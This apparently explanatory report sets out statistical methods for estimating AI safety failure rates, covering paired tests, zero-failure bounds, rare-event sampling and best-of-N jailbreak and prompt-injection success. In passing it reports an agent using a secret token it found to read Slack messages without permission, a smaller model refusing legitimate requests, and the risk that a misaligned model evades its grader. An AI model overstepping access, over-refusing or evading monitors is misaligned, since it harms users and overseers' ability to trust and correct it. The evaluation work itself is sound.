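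For smaller improvements, the choice of interval can decide the conclusion. Suppose an old model fails 120 of 1,000 tasks and a new model fails 95 of the same tasks. The separate intervals for their failure rates, roughly 10% to 14% and 8% to 11.5%, overlap, so many readers would conclude there is no real difference. If the tester treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the interval on the 2.5-point difference runs from −0.2 to 5.2 points, which is also consistent with no improvement.

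But both models did the same tasks, so the tester can compare their scores task by task. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how to do this. The tester takes the difference between the two models' scores on each task, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of tasks. This gives the standard error of the average difference. Suppose both models failed the same 80 tasks, the old model alone failed another 40, and the new model alone failed another 15. The standard error is then about 0.74 points, and the interval is now 1.1 to 3.9 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Pairing narrows the interval because it removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others for every model.

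The paired count also shows that the new model fails 15 tasks the old one passed. A developer should look at these even if total failures have fallen, since a user whose work resembles them will find the new model worse.

Prompts for the same scenario aren't independent, just as repeated runs of the same task aren't, so the scenario is the right unit of analysis. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous biomedical disclosures, has 24 core scenarios with several prompts each and compares models by their average difference per scenario.

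Developers also need to correct for the number of comparisons they make. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a public ranking of nine language models on a general knowledge test. Nine models give 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correction for that number, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) similarly concludes from six models on 1,497 shared questions that claims about which model ranks higher are reliable only if the analysis accounts for both pairing and multiple comparisons. System cards that compare a new model with several others across dozens of categories have the same problem, and some of the gains and losses they report will be due to chance.

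### Tests built from the old model's failures

When a test is built from an old model's failures, a new model's lead on it comes partly from regression to the mean. An extreme measurement is usually part luck, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. A patient who joins a trial because of one unusually high blood pressure reading will probably have a lower one next time, with or without treatment. Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, warn that in studies without a control group, people are likely to mistake this change for a treatment effect.

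Language models produce the same effect because their answers vary from run to run. Suppose a tester has 10,000 prompts. The old model always fails 500 of them and fails each of the other 9,500 with a probability of 5%. One run gives about 975 failures, and the tester makes those prompts the new test. The old model's failure rate on this test is 100% by construction. If the tester runs the old model again, it will fail the same 500 prompts and about 24 of the other 475, or 54% of the test, so its failures appear to have fallen by almost half even though the model has not changed.

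*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recommends using a comparison group or a period without intervention to reveal regression to the mean. The equivalent for a language model is to run the old model again on the finished test. The tester should use the 54% from that run as the baseline and discard the 100%.

A fresh run doesn't remove all of the bias, however. Suppose the new model also fails 9.75% of the full 10,000 prompts, but its failures are unrelated to the old model's. It will fail only about 10% of the 975 selected prompts, compared with 54% for the old model. The test would seem to show a large improvement, even though the two models are equally bad. To check for this, the tester can build a second test from the new model's failures in the same way and run both models on it. Here the new model would fail 54% and the old one about 10%, and the supposed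 improvement would disappear. The tester could also run both models on a fresh random sample from the full set of prompts.

This bias may account for some of Astra's lead on the hostile prompts built to break earlier models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts in that set, compared with 5.8% for Sol. Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also did better against attackers that looked for its own weaknesses by adapting to its answers during the conversation.

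OpenAI's factual-accuracy test uses conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. It measures whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the flagged one. The measure of repeated errors is much more exposed to selection, because it covers only errors that an earlier model is known to have made. The measure of any factual error is therefore a better guide to whether the new model is more accurate.

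### Describing the failures that remain

A remaining failure rate of 3.0% is hard to interpret without a count, since it could be 9 failures in 300 trials or 90 in 3,000. The denominator for each category also matters. In the workplace table, Sol's rate for unauthorised transactions without the policy is 38.0%, about twice its overall rate of 18.8%, so the category rates must have their own smaller denominators, perhaps only the tasks in which a transaction was possible. Readers can't add these rates up or work out what share of Astra's remaining failures were data leaks.

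Reports should also break down failure counts by severity. If the total falls by 80% while the number of the most serious failures stays the same, the improvement is mostly in minor failures. OpenAI does this in its simulated deployment of Astra on past coding tasks, grading behaviour from 0 to 4 and reporting the number of flags at level 3 or above for each model. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

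OpenAI also describes four of these cases. In one, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation showed that it had permission to take the token. Examples like this let readers judge the severity grade for themselves. They are more useful if the developer explains how it picked them, since it could have chosen the mildest.

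Failures may be spread across many tasks or concentrated in a few, and the two patterns call for different responses. If 30 failures come from three tasks that the model fails every time, the developer has three specific problems to fix and can warn users about them. If they come from 30 different tasks, there may be no obvious pattern, and users can't easily avoid the failures. OpenAI tested whether dots would adapt when permissions or the scope of a task changed partway through. They passed 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. The four failures all involved some ambiguity about what was allowed. Four failures are only weak evidence of a pattern, but users learn more from knowing that dots may struggle when the limits are unclear than from a pass rate of 91.8%.

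A developer should list every measure that got worse, even if the overall result improved. The CONSORT guidance asks researchers to report all harms, including those they looked for but did not see, and strongly discourages any threshold for deciding which ones to report. OpenAI's card reports that Astra had fewer flags overall than Sol in simulated deployment, but more for searching for credentials. OpenAI also notes that some of the higher robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

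The GPT-5.5 Instant card uses a paired test to compare the model with its predecessor and marks statistically significant changes with an asterisk. On difficult prompts, the unsafe rate rose significantly for gore, from 13.3% to 29.7%, and for sexual content, from 14.3% to 19.4%. The rate for hate rose from 9.6% to 17.3% without an asterisk, and OpenAI describes the two models as comparable there. The rate nearly doubled, so "unclear" would be a better description.

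Reports should hold gains and losses to the same standard of evidence. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, and OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. That is a fair reason for caution, but it would apply equally if the model had done better.

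## Upper bounds when few or no failures are seen

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. OpenAI's dots, for example, passed all 17 episodes with an explicit permission change, but an agent that fails one such episode in ten would still pass 17 in a row about one time in six.

### No failures

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

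(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. Reducing it tenfold, to 0.1%, takes ten times as many clean trials, or 3,000. In small tests the rule is slightly conservative. For the 17 episodes it gives 17.6%, while the exact equation gives 16.2%.

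The 3 depends on the confidence level, rising to 4.6 at 99%, and on whether the tester computes a one-sided bound or the upper end of a two-sided interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which reserves half of the permitted error for the lower end and gives about 3.7/*n* at 95% confidence. Two developers who each saw no failures in 300 trials could therefore publish bounds of 1.0% and 1.2%, and readers could compare them only if both stated the method.

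A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. If the limit is a 0.1% failure rate and the test has 3,000 trials, even a model with a true failure rate of 0.01% will fail the test about a quarter of the time.

### A few failures

When the test does find failures, the same reasoning applies to the chance of seeing that many or fewer. For *x* failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that solves

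Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing from *k* = 0 to *k* = *x*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* trials fail. This is the upper limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval, the "exact" interval that gave just under 1.2% for six failures in 1,000 trials. With *x* = 0, only the first term remains and the equation reduces to the one above. For low failure rates, the solution is roughly a fixed number divided by *n*:

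| Failures | Bound is about | In 300 trials | In 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| 6 | 11.8/*n* | 3.9% | 0.39% |

A single failure therefore adds many trials to the number a tester needs. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail.

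The approximate interval in many textbooks, the measured rate plus or minus about two standard errors, is unreliable when few or no failures are seen. With no failures, the measured rate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% however small the test was. The exact method avoids this problem, but its intervals are somewhat too wide on average.

### The Bayesian version

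The exact bound means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 trials without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. People usually read it as a 95% probability that the model's failure rate is below 1%. To say that, a tester needs a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

The usual starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *x* failures in *n* trials, Bayes' rule turns it into a Beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x* + 1. With no failures, the 95th percentile of this distribution is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which for 300 trials is again 1.0%. The two approaches give almost the same number, but the Bayesian one lets people say what they want to say, that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, provided that they accept the prior.

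The bound depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, lowers the bound after 300 clean trials to about 0.64%. If a developer keeps the uniform prior but adds 1,000 clean trials of the previous model as though the new model had run them, the bound drops to 0.23%, mostly because of the previous model's record. A more extreme prior gives a 50% chance that the model never fails and spreads the other 50% evenly over all rates. After 300 clean trials, the probability that the model never fails is 99.7%, so the 95% upper bound is zero. That result comes almost entirely from the initial assumption that the model had a 50% chance of being perfect. A developer that publishes a Bayesian bound should therefore state the prior and also report the bound under a uniform prior.

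### How low testing alone can go

Makers of life-critical systems have historically had to show failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

Requirements of this size for some safety-critical systems prompted Littlewood and Strigini's well-known 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, as they recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper concludes that testing alone can't demonstrate such rates in any feasible time. It also points out that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its requirements. *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*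 (Strigini and Fenton, 1996) still considered a sound demonstration of very high dependability impossible before the software was in operation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, but notes that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

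Testers of language models have an advantage, since they can run thousands of copies at once. To show a failure rate below one in a million, they need three million clean trials. If each trial takes an agent ten minutes, that is 57 years of running time, which a thousand parallel copies could finish in three weeks. Grading is probably the harder part. A grader that raises one false alarm in 10,000 trials would flag 300 harmless ones, and people would have to read them all. For a rate of one in a billion, the number of trials, the running time and the number of false alarms would all be a thousand times larger.

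If the developer retrains the model to remove a fault after a failure, the earlier clean trials belong to a different model, and the count starts again. Even an unbroken record justifies confidence about only a short run of further trials. Under a uniform prior on the failure rate, a model that has completed *n* trials without failing has about an even chance of completing the next *n* without failing.

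### Trials that are not independent

All of these bounds assume that each trial is an independent draw. When the draws are not independent, the bound is too low, sometimes by a large factor. The 95% covers only sampling error and does not measure confidence in the safety argument as a whole.

Suppose a tester records 1,000 clean runs, made up of 50 scenarios run 20 times each. The rule of three gives 0.3%. But the later runs of a scenario add less information than the first. The intra-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if all runs of a scenario end the same way. With *m* runs per scenario, the effective sample size is

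*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 runs are worth 1,000 / 6.7, or about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 2%. Adding more runs of the same scenarios hardly improves it:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 149 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 200 | 165 | 1.8% |
| 500 | 2 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

With no failures, every run has the same result, so the tester can't estimate ρ from the test. The tester can use a value from an older model that failed the same scenarios more often or, more cautiously, count scenarios instead of runs. Fifty clean scenarios give a bound of 5.8%, which holds whatever the correlation is, as long as the tester drew the scenarios independently.

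There is good evidence that failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated maths problems from templates by changing the names and numbers. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from problems in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Two other models had similar concentrations of failures, 86% and 81%, on other templates. A tester whose fixed list of fractions left out 2/7 could have run tests for weeks and missed most of the failures on the first template.

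The wording of a prompt matters as much. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the probability of a harmful answer at less than one in a million. For the most harmful of 25 rewordings, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could spread most potently, the estimate was 19%. Testers could not have found this higher rate by running the original wording thousands of times.

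### Failures the grader misses

A clean record means only that the grader found no failures. If the grader catches a share *s* of real failures, the rate of visible failures is *s* × *p*. The rule of three applies to that rate, so the bound on the real rate is 3/(*s* × *n*). If the grader catches 80% of failures, the bound rises by a quarter, from 1% to 1.25% after 300 clean trials. In the 50-scenario example, it rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, more than eight times the tester's initial 0.3%.

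The tester also has to estimate the 80% catch rate. If the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 68%, which raises the bound by almost half instead of a quarter. Combining these two 95% bounds guarantees only 90% confidence overall. Known failures may also be easier to catch than new ones, because people had to notice them first.

Reading only the trials that the grader flagged removes false alarms but can't find failures the grader missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged trials can find them, but the sample has to be large when failures are rare. Finding no missed failures in a sample of 300 shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of unflagged trials contain one. Planting known failures of several kinds among the transcripts usually takes less work as a way to measure the grader's catch rate.

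Corrections of this kind don't work if the grader misses one type of failure completely. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades the grader. For such behaviour, *s* is close to zero, and a clean record of any length puts no bound on the failure rate.

### Stopping rules and chosen checkpoints

The bound also assumes that the tester fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose a tester wants to show a failure rate below 1% and checks the results after 299, 473, 628 and 773 trials, the smallest numbers that allow up to zero, one, two and three failures respectively. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% will pass at least one of these checks about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

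Restarting the count after each failure is much worse. The same model will eventually complete 299 trials in a row without a failure, after about 1,900 trials on average. A patient tester can get a bound of 1% for almost any model this way, and the published record would show no failures. The Bayesian calculation doesn't depend on why the tester stopped, but it must include every trial, so leaving out the earlier failures invalidates it too.

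Choosing the best of several checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, produces lucky passes just as repeating a test and reporting the best result does. A developer that picks the best of eight checkpoints after 300 trials on each can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error by eight, which makes the bound for the selected checkpoint about 5.1/*n*, or 1.7%. Alternatively, the developer can choose a checkpoint using one set of tasks and test it on a fresh set, where the ordinary 3/*n* bound applies.

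### Sampling where failures are likely

Several papers from 2026 try to measure failure rates too low for plain sampling. Most of them use importance sampling or a method called splitting.

In importance sampling, the tester draws more of the inputs that tend to cause failures, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose all of a model's failures come from 1% of inputs, and it fails on 1% of those. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so 10,000 ordinary trials would produce about one failure. If the tester instead draws half of the 10,000 trials from the risky 1%, there will be about 50 failures. Risky inputs are now 50 times as common as in ordinary trials, so each failure counts as 1/50. The weighted total is still about one failure in 10,000 trials, but the estimate is far less noisy because it is based on about 50 failures.

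The tester has to find the risky inputs first. Kim and colleagues begin by filling the slots in a maths template at random and running the model on the results. They look at which values appear in the failures, make those values more likely, and repeat this ten times. They then mix the new distribution with the original, which supplies between 10% and 50% of the draws, so that no input becomes too rare. They sample from this mixture and average the weighted failures.

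The method's largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where it needed 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling for an equally narrow interval. That figure applies when the final answer is a majority vote over 16 attempts, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors. With a vote over four attempts on the same template, the method needed almost as many runs as plain sampling. Most of the other reductions were by a factor of between 1 and 17.

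The intervals use a normal approximation, so the result is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. Kim and colleagues checked that the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but this required a reference value from an enormous number of simulated draws on stored answers. Nobody has such a value for a new and very rare failure. If the search misses a cluster of failures, the draws may also give less information about that cluster than plain sampling would. If only 10% of draws come from the original distribution, 10,000 draws could give as little information about the cluster as 1,000 ordinary ones. When a model had no failures on a template, Kim and colleagues used the exact zero-failure bound instead. With no failures in a million runs, their upper bound on the failure rate was 0.00053% at 99% confidence, two-sided.

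Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They keep the question fixed and ask how often the model would answer it harmfully, which matters because a user can send the same question many times. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and compute the average difference.
2. Add this difference to the activations while the model runs, which makes harmful answers more common.
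3. Sample answers from this altered model and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
4. Weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.001. On 313 harmful questions, estimates from 1,000 answers per question mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

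However, the comparison left out questions for which the 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report some far lower estimates, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for one question to Phi-4, which plain sampling can't check. This type of estimator is correct on average, but if the altered model rarely gives a particular harmful answer, most runs will miss it and produce estimates that are too low. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

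### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Suppose the failure is an extremely long answer that wastes computing power. The tester runs 100 prompts, keeps the 10 with the longest answers, and changes them slightly to produce 100 new prompts whose answers are at least as long. The tester then repeats these steps once. If 30 of the next 100 answers exceed the length limit, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

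Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this approach using only the model's answers. They generate prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens from the vocabulary of a separate open model. This gives every prompt a known probability, which the calculation needs, but the prompts are not a sample of real requests. The estimates varied substantially with the open model that supplied the vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in deployment. The estimates can still show which of two models is worse on the same prompts.

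Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply splitting to the internal activations of very small models. They estimate the probability that a model picks one particular word-piece as its next output, which ranges from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They could compare their estimates with results from about 4.3 billion random inputs, a much stronger check than is possible for a large model. For the rarest events, older methods based on importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Such an estimate is dangerous in a safety report because it could be mistaken for evidence of safety, even though it gives no upper bound on the probability.

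Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased than its strongest competitor, but its errors varied more from event to event and included some large underestimates. The competitor tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may prefer the method that overestimates, and they describe their work as estimation rather than certification.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer variant that samples only from the original model and needs no invented prompts. It periodically shifts more of the sampling towards partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports better efficiency and reliability than plain sampling on safety-related tasks.

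### A guarantee from below

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound, rather than an upper bound, on the probability that a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. Their method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at each token, and explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When a partial answer is already harmful, the method adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total. The unexplored branches may also contain harmful answers, so the true probability is at least this total.

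On a request for bomb ingredients, the method showed that Llama-3.2-3B gives a harmful answer at least 4 times in 10 million at one setting. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true probability could be anywhere between these two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The guarantee also depends on the definition of harm, which in this test was any answer naming one of three acids.

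A lower bound on the failure rate can disprove a safety claim but cannot establish one. This result would refute a developer's claim that the rate for that prompt is below one in 10 million, but it would neither refute nor establish a claim that the rate is below one in a million.

| Work | Models | Samples and saving | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1,000 to 1 million draws; up to 156 times fewer | Estimate with an approximate interval |
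| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi | 500 to 1,000 answers per question; 10 to 20 times fewer | Estimate |
| Eshra and colleagues | Ten open models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | As few as 200 evaluations | Estimate for artificial prompts |
| Parulekar and Liu | Models with one, two and four layers | Rates down to 10⁻⁹ | Estimate |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4 | About 1,000 generated tokens per prompt | Guaranteed lower bound |

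None of these methods gives a tighter guaranteed upper bound than the rule of three. They are still worth running, because they can find failures that plain sampling would miss, and a high estimate is a good reason not to release a model. A low estimate is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures. A developer with 3,000 independent trials and no failures, plus an importance-sampling estimate of a 0.001% failure rate, should report the upper bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence and, separately, the estimate with the assumptions behind it.

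## Repeated attempts, long tasks and large-scale use

An upper bound of 0.1% applies to a single trial, but a released model may run millions of times, and an attacker can keep sending a request until it works. If the model fails each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In *Q* uses, the expected number of failures is

*Q* × *p*

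If the chance of failure on each attempt, *p*, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 63%, and ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

The first formula matters most when a single failure is enough to cause serious harm, for example when an attacker needs only one working set of instructions for a weapon. The second suits harms that add up, such as bad medical advice. Unlike the first, it holds even when failures come in clusters, as long as *p* is the average rate over all *Q* uses. But clustering makes the actual total less predictable. For example, most weeks might pass without a failure, and then many might occur at once when a malicious web page becomes popular.

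The first formula also shows how much a partial improvement helps. In the schematic case, where the failure rate fell from 12% to 0.6%, the old model has a 50% chance of doing something forbidden within 5 or 6 tasks, and the new one within about 115. The improvement only delays the first failure, since both models are almost certain to fail at least once over 1,000 such tasks, but it reduces the number of failures by 95% however long the model runs.

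A long task is also a series of attempts. If an agent takes 200 actions per task and each has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, about 18% of its tasks will include at least one unsafe action. A developer that publishes a failure rate therefore has to say whether it is per action, per task or per attacker.

### GPT-6 Astra and prompt injection

OpenAI reports results on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in outside content) both per query and over several attempts. The success rates already given, 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra, are per query and come from an internal test in which GPT-Red, an automated attacker, writes the attacks.

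The other test used 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems. The attacks are meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money while it is coding or using a computer. The estimated chance that at least one attack would succeed in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

Both tests show a large improvement, but neither figure can be converted into the other. Putting OpenAI's per-query failure rates into the formula gives 3.1% for Astra and 44% for Sol after 15 attempts. Astra's result is less than half the rate on Gray Swan's attacks, and Sol's is far above it. The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, and Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. "99.79% robust" and "8.5% attack success" are incomplete without the test and the number of attempts.

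### The spread across scenarios

Even within Gray Swan's test, the rate at 15 attempts isn't enough to predict the rate at 1,000. A tester would see a rate of 8.5% at 15 attempts if every scenario failed on 0.59% of attempts, or if 8.5% of the scenarios failed every time and the rest never did. The table adds an intermediate case where half of the scenarios fail less than once in 10,000 attempts and a few fail often.

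| Spread of failure rates | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario fails 0.59% of the time | 0.59% | 8.5% | 45% | 99.7% |
| Most almost never fail, a few fail often | 0.9% | 8.5% | 21% | 37% |
| 8.5% always fail, the rest never | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

If attempts at the same scenario are independent, any other spread gives a result between the first and last rows. An attacker with 1,000 attempts might therefore succeed in anywhere from 8.5% to 99.7% of scenarios. The best fix also depends on the spread. In the last row, the developer has a short list of broken scenarios to fix. In the first, no scenario stands out, and limiting the number of attempts would help more.

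The first column implies that Astra's single-attempt failure rate on Gray Swan's attacks was at least 0.59%, almost three times the 0.21% on OpenAI's internal test. One possible reason is that OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra's training had included that kind of attacker.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread instead of guessing it. They make *n* attempts at each harmful request, count the successes for each, and fit a Beta distribution to the underlying success rates. One of its parameters, α, describes how the requests are distributed near zero. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so the overall rate climbs slowly. The predicted rate at a larger number of attempts *N* is

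rate at *N* ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 attempts. If α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% within 1,000 attempts, and if α is 0.1, it predicts 68%. In tests on real attacks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

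They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse with repeated attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that makes superficial changes to the text of a request did worse than another method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. The ranking of two models could reverse in the same way, so a developer that tests each prompt only once may release the model that is easier to break with repeated attempts.

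The formula assumes a Beta distribution, under which no request is completely immune and the predicted rate climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. If a model would never answer some requests, the formula will overstate the risk at very large numbers of attempts. The fitted α applies only to the combination of requests, attack, model and judge it was fitted on. To let readers make their own estimates, a developer can publish the number of successes for each scenario, or at least the overall rate at several numbers of attempts, as OpenAI's chart of the Gray Swan results does for 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

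### What repeated sampling finds

Most safety benchmarks give a model each prompt once or a few times. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that judging prompts as safe or unsafe from a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of them, and recommends at least three answers per prompt. Three answers are enough to label most prompts, but they give little information about how often a prompt fails. A prompt that fails 10% of the time will pass three trials in a row 73% of the time. After three clean answers, the 95% upper confidence bound on a prompt's failure rate is still 63%, and lowering it to 3% takes about 100 clean answers.

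*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared shallow and deep testing on four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B), using 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. Each model answered each prompt 3 times in the shallow test and 100 times in the deep test, both at temperature zero, the setting that makes answers vary least. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures in the deep test. The other write-up of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three answers, and that estimates for most prompts settled only after 20 to 50 answers.

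In the study, Gemma and GPT-OSS had nearly the same shallow scores, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, but the deep test implied about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS.

However, more sampling can't fully explain the apparent gap. Averaged over the same prompts, 3 answers per prompt estimate the same failure rate as 100, only with more noise. The scoring also changed between the tests. An answer that did not clearly refuse a harmful request got half marks in the shallow test but counted as a full failure in the deep test. Gemma gave such answers 14% of the time. Under the shallow rule, its deep results would score about 0.88, so the scoring change accounts for roughly half of the gap.

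The definition of failure matters just as much. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text rather than dangerous help. If only harmful answers count as failures, Broadwater estimates about 5,400 per 100,000 for Gemma and 1,300 for GPT-OSS. A language model graded the answers, and the only human check was a review of 100 of them. The study is good evidence that sampling only a few answers per prompt misses intermittent failures, but weaker evidence of how much it understates the overall failure rate.

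A simpler experiment separates the effect of repetition from the effect of jailbreaks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, without any jailbreak. The judge model flagged no unsafe answers when they sent each request once, but it flagged at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests when they sent each 100 times.

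These results are compatible. If every request had the same 0.69% chance of failure per attempt, half of them would fail at least once within 100 attempts, but a single pass through all 50 requests would still produce no failures about 70% of the time.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. By the same formula, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one in a set of 100 about 63% of the time, if its errors are independent. Nguyen and colleagues warn about this and do not know their judge's error rate. Some of the answers from their repeated runs were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and a cruder check that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks. Before a developer reports a rate over many attempts, people should read the flagged answers.

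### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Repeated attempts at the same request are only part of the problem, because a deployed model also meets many requests that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of them will be. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one bad answer is

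1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different rate for each attempt. The queries with the highest probabilities usually contribute most of the risk, and a small test is likely to miss them. For example, a query that occurs once in 100,000 will probably not appear among 1,000 test queries.

The method extrapolates to these missing queries from the test queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and keep the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the same relationship holds beyond the test set, the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually high values, gives some reason to expect a straight line,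 but doesn't guarantee one for any particular model.

The method was tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each substance. Most of the forecasts were about the model producing one specific harmful sentence, because the probability of that takes little compute to calculate. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

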